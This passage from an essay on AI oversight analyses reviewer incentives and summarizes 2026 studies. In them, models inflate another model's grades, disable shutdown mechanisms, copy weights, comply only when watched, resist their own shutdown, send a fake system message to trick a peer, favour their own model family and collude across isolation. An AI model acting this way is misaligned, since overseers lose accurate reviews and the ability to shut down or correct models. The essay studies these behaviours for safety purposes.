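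The worker and reviewer are now only partly opposed, because a false accusation lowers the utility of both. This makes the verdict more useful, but the reviewer's incentive to check weakens as the worker improves. A reviewer that checks perfectly gains an average of 0.13*c* when 13 per cent of the work is faulty, and only 0.01*c* when 1 per cent is. If the effort of checking lowers its utility by more than that, the reviewer will stop.

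Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse this problem as a game between a solver, which is tempted to give persuasive wrong answers, and an auditor. The auditor earns *c* for catching a bad answer, loses *f* for a false alarm and pays *a* for each audit. At equilibrium, the share of good answers is

(*c* − *a*)/(*c* + *f*).

The solver's punishment doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose *c* is 1, *f* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.1, so that 75 per cent of answers are good. If the solver gains 1 from a bad answer and loses 4 when the auditor catches it, the auditor checks a quarter of the answers. Doubling the loss to 8 halves the share checked, but 75 per cent of answers are still good. Raising *c*, the auditor's reward for a catch, to 5 increases the share of good answers to 94 per cent. Overseers who concentrate on punishing the worker may therefore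 get less checking without getting better work.

Agarwal and colleagues tested different rewards on a pair of 7-billion-parameter models. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test that it expected the program to fail. A hidden set of tests determined whether the program was correct, so the evidence again came from outside the pair. Because training doesn't generally settle into the theoretical equilibrium, they also tried a controller that switched between eight sets of rewards as the models changed.

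With the controller, the share of tasks on which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent. The share stayed near 60 per cent when the researchers used either of two fixed sets of rewards or trained the solver without an auditor. On a separate set of programming tasks, the solver trained with the controller again gave fewer wrong programs than the one trained with simple fixed rewards (57 per cent against 84 per cent), but it declined to answer more often and solved fewer tasks. The researchers ran each training method only once, so they can't tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

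Models may also fail to infer what behavior a reward scheme encourages. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to choose between truthful and misleading reports under different audit rules. When the options listed their expected payoffs, the models overwhelmingly chose the truthful report under a rule that rewarded honesty and a misleading one under a rule that rewarded omissions. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, even when it had the highest expected payoff. Overseers who want a reviewer to respond to its incentives may need to state the payoffs explicitly or train the reviewer on them.

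## Models that protect other models

The agents in the peer-checking game earned points for approving each other's work. Language models also protect one another without being rewarded for it, and some deceive the people in charge to do so. This is a problem for any scheme in which a bad review can get a model shut down, because a reviewer inclined to protect the other model has a reason to hide that model's faults.

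Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, call this behaviour peer preservation. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, routine tasks at a fictional company. In each scenario, doing the task properly would lead to the shutdown of a second model or the loss of its weights. For example, a model had to grade a year of financial results that showed steady losses. The company's guidelines required the lowest grade, which would trigger the second model's shutdown. The first model had no instructions to prevent this.

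The researchers looked for four kinds of misconduct: inflating another model's marks, disabling the shutdown mechanism, copying that model's weights to a different server, and following the rules only while believing somebody was watching. Every model did at least some of these.

### Does a hostile history remove the protection?

Each tested model also had a record of how well it had worked with the other model, either in a company file or in a summary in its memory. The record included a trust score out of 10, which was 9.5 for a trusted partner, 5.2 for a neutral one, and 2.1 for a hostile, uncooperative one.

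Overseers apparently can't create antagonism between models just by describing it. In the hostile condition, the models still protected partners that they recognised as uncooperative, though less often than they protected trusted ones. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, *Fortune*, 2026) reports some of the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted partner in 99.7 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97 per cent. Each figure covers only one kind of misconduct, and other models and scenarios produced much lower rates.

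A bad history is also a much weaker motive than opposed goals. The tested model had reason to dislike its partner but nothing to gain from the partner's shutdown. People who dislike a colleague may still be unwilling to get that colleague fired. To test the proposal for opposed AI systems, researchers would have to make the reviewer better off when the other model is shut down.

Some models also protected themselves more when another model was present. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when it had a partner and 1 per cent when it didn't. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were shut down, its partner would "lose its partner". Two models that reason this way share an interest in keeping both running.

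### Refusing openly and deceiving

Claude Haiku 4.5 usually protected its partner by refusing the task. It told the user that the shutdown would be unethical, argued that its partner deserved an appeal, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of going ahead. The other models tended to act covertly. Some inflated marks only when they thought nobody was monitoring them.

A model that openly refuses to check another model interferes with oversight, but the overseers know that the check hasn't happened and can give the task to somebody else. A false pass mark looks like a successful check. One model can defeat a check this way without any agreement with the model it protects, which may have done nothing to prompt it.

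The deception seems to be more than confusion. In its private notes, Gemini 3 Flash weighed giving accurate marks against protecting its partner. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, used a second model to classify Kimi K2.5's written reasoning in cases of misconduct. In 99 per cent of these cases, the second model judged that Kimi had recognised the conflict with its instructions and given a reason for its choice.

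### Models protect people too

The replication used five of the original models and mostly confirmed the pattern. Models protected their partners whatever the relationship, and more so when the trust score was higher. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, perhaps because Google had changed the model. The replication therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size, and the 99.7 percent figure may no longer describe the current model.

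The replication also replaced the second model with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The four models tested protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, which one would expect if they were already inclined to form a coalition against people. The result is less reassuring for overseers, because their reviewer still hides bad results. But if the models are generally reluctant to get anyone fired, developers might do better to train them to grade accurately whatever the consequences than to make them hostile to other AI systems.

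Further tests in the replication found no simple trend. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, smaller models tended to protect their partners more. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash copy weights more often, but it had the opposite effect on Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2.

The replication also tested a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, after each of three stages of its training as an assistant. The table shows the model's average rates across the three relationships.

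| Behaviour | First stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| Following the rules only when watched | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| All four kinds added together | 16.3% | 15.1% |

A developer who measured only weight copying would have concluded that training had mostly solved the problem. The result comes from one small model, but it is a reason to measure several kinds of misconduct at once.

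### Could the scenario explain the behaviour?

The company was invented, and the model read in its files about both a past relationship and an approaching shutdown. A model trained on much fiction could take this as a cue to play the loyal colleague. Potter and colleagues list role-play as a possible explanation, along with patterns copied from training text, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team doesn't know which explanation is right.

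Calling the other model a "peer" also suggests an equal who is owed some loyalty. The comparison with human employees makes solidarity among machines a less likely explanation, but it fits loyalty among colleagues just as well. Researchers could test this by describing the other model as a program or a tool and leaving out the history.

According to Kahn, research at Google DeepMind found that earlier reports of models scheming to save themselves depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of a goal. Without such language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. The team also ran the weight-copying scenarios in software that companies use to build AI agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights. The copying was therefore not caused by unusual test software, though the scenarios were still invented.

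The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. This could bias the results in either direction, since a model might behave well to pass the test or misbehave because it thinks nothing is at stake. The replication suggests that one possible reason small models protected their partners more is that they were less aware of being tested. If so, the lower rates for large models may understate how often they would protect their partners outside a test.

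The possibility that the models were role-playing would be less reassuring if real workplaces gave them the same cues, because a reviewer that hides a failing grade while playing a part has still hidden it. But few companies keep a file on how much two AI agents trust each other, so the rates in these scenarios are a poor estimate of how often ordinary reviewers would hide failing grades.

### How models treat one another at work

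*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studies a milder tendency in more ordinary situations. It defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another possible subject of welfare, for its own sake. The study comes from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The study tested Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in seven settings. In one, the model managed a second model that was receiving abusive comments on its code, and could comfort the second model or report the reviewer. In another, it could give up places in a queue for computing time so that another agent could work. In other settings, it saw a message from an agent struggling with a mathematical proof, or had to build an experiment that could distress the model being tested.

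Claude showed regard in 38 per cent of cases on average, and the other models in 27 to 32 per cent. The ranking changed greatly between settings. Grok, for example, almost never comforted anyone, but it was the most willing to give up its place in the queue. Responsibility also seemed to matter. Claude, Gemini and GPT together comforted a model they managed 43 per cent of the time, but supported a struggling equal only 14 per cent.

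The researchers then varied the circumstances to see what affected Claude.

| What varied | How Claude responded |
|---|---|
| Distress in the other agent's message | Kept to its own task at low and moderate levels, almost always helped at high ones |
| Number of conversations left unchecked if it stepped in to stop abuse | Always stepped in when fewer than three, less often as the number rose |
| Size of the model in an experiment | Voiced more concern for larger models (rank correlation 0.86 across 66 models) |
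| Its own role | Nearly always shared when responsible for every agent's results, almost never when responsible only for its own service |

The second row covers only three of the six conversations, because the cost made no difference in the others. The last row is the most useful for oversight, because it shows that a few sentences about a model's job can almost eliminate its generosity. Telling a reviewer that it is responsible only for the accuracy of its reviews might have a similar effect, though Cassel and colleagues didn't test this.

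Conflicts of interest sometimes led to antagonism. When a model refused to give up its place in the computing queue, the waiting agent occasionally tried to trick it. One Gemini agent sent a Kimi agent a fake system message saying the exercise was over and it should cancel its jobs. These agents had no record of hostility, but one could work only if the other gave way.

### Favouring one's own family

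Claude showed regard in 48 per cent of cases when the other model was also a Claude, and in 36 per cent when it came from another company. Gemini also favoured its own family, while Grok treated other Groks worse than it treated other models. Claude's preference appeared in five of the seven settings, but in one of these, conversation monitoring, the result did not hold when the researchers repeated the test. Gemini's preference came mainly from two settings.

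A name alone can produce this favouritism. Cassel and colleagues studied one setting where Claude could share resources with another agent, and varied the agent's actual model and its label separately. GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8 got resources 51 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5 got them 15 per cent of the time. The label had a clear effect, but the effect of the actual model was not significant.

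This suggests an easy precaution against favouritism, hiding from a reviewer which model it is reviewing. That may not always work, since a reviewer could recognise the style of a model from its own family, but Claude didn't seem to do so here. If overseers leave the label visible, they need to check it, because a model could get better treatment by falsely claiming to belong to the reviewer's family. Choosing a reviewer from another company should also reduce the favouritism, in line with Drexler's proposal for varied critics.

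Reading the models' explanations is less likely to help. When Claude gave resources to an agent labelled as Claude, it cited efficiency in 76 per cent of sessions. When it withheld them from an agent with a different label, it cited the need to focus on its own task in 87 per cent. Across all settings, Claude admitted being influenced by the other model's identity in about 10 per cent of its dealings with other Claudes, denied it in about 3 per cent, and usually didn't mention identity. The researchers could read only summaries of its private reasoning, so it may have considered identity more often than this.

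These experiments measured help and comfort, but a reviewer that is kind to a model might still report its faults. The earlier finding that model judges give higher scores to models like themselves is more direct evidence that reviews could be biased.

### Apparent concern and its causes

Cassel and colleagues say they measured only apparent regard. A model that comforts another may be imitating human manners, avoiding anything that looks like harm, or extending its trained helpfulness to other agents. It may also assume that the two share a goal. The models mentioned being tested in under 1 per cent of transcripts, but they could have suspected it without saying so. Claude responds to distress and cost as one would expect if its concern were real, but its response to a false label suggests something shallower.

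No one has shown that concern for model welfare leads current models to collude. When the models departed from their instructions in the research setting, they did so openly, for example by giving the tested model a way to end the experiment, and none secretly sabotaged the research. Claude refused 98 per cent of requests to train a model in a way that would compromise its reports about its own welfare, but the models almost never refused the experiments that the researchers considered most valuable for safety. Cassel and colleagues do cite another 2026 study in which Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged research that would have removed another model's ability to withdraw consent. In that study, the experimenters had written the opening of Gemini's response, which raised concerns about welfare.

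### How much regard would sustain silence?

If models do care about one another, the earlier games show how strong the concern would have to be. Suppose each of the two faulty AI systems adds a fraction *a* of the other's payoff to its own. System A's utility is then:

| | B keeps silent | B exposes A |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps silent** | 2 + 2*a* | 3*a* |
| **A exposes B** | 3 | 1 + *a* |

If B keeps silent, A prefers silence when 2 + 2*a* > 3, which means *a* must be above one half. If B exposes A, A prefers silence when 3*a* > 1 + *a*, which gives the same threshold. Two systems that care about each other more than half as much as about themselves will therefore both keep silent, even if they meet only once, can't communicate and know nothing about each other's code. Most of Drexler's conditions for disrupting collusion would not affect them.

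Nearly opposed systems would need much stronger regard for each other to cooperate. In the market where two sellers compete for business worth 8, each values the outcome at (4 + *g*)(1 + *a*) if both price high, and at 8 if it undercuts the other. Here *g* is what each seller gains from high prices beyond half of the 8, and *a* is the weight it gives the other's payoff. High prices are therefore stable when *a* is at least (4 − *g*)/(4 + *g*), which is 0.6 when *g* is 1 and about 0.95 when *g* is 0.1.

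If two systems have exactly opposite utility functions and each adds the other's utility to its own with weight *a*, their preferences don't change until *a* reaches 1. The first system's utility becomes *u*₁ + *a*(−*u*₁), or (1 − *a*)*u*₁, and the second's becomes −(1 − *a*)*u*₁, so they are still exact opposites. This assumes that each cares about satisfying the other's preferences. If each instead wants the other to keep running, whatever the other prefers, both can gain from a plan that prevents a shutdown. Peer preservation looks more like this second kind of concern, so it could weaken the check that two systems provide on each other even if their original goals were perfectly opposed.

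### Coordination among agents with no opposed goals

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated and coordinated during an evaluation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The incident shows that AI agents can coordinate on a large scale despite attempts to separate them. It isn't evidence that an adversarial scheme failed, because the agents had no opposed goals. It is unclear whether the agents cared about one another. Cassel and colleagues suggest that they may have treated the group as a single self, so that helping another agent was a way of helping themselves.

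Copies of one model can evidently either collude or sabotage one another, depending on the objectives and communication channels people give them. Cassel and colleagues cite an August 2026 report from Anthropic in which groups of Claude agents colluded "almost immediately" when they had a private channel, but sabotaged one another when their objectives conflicted.
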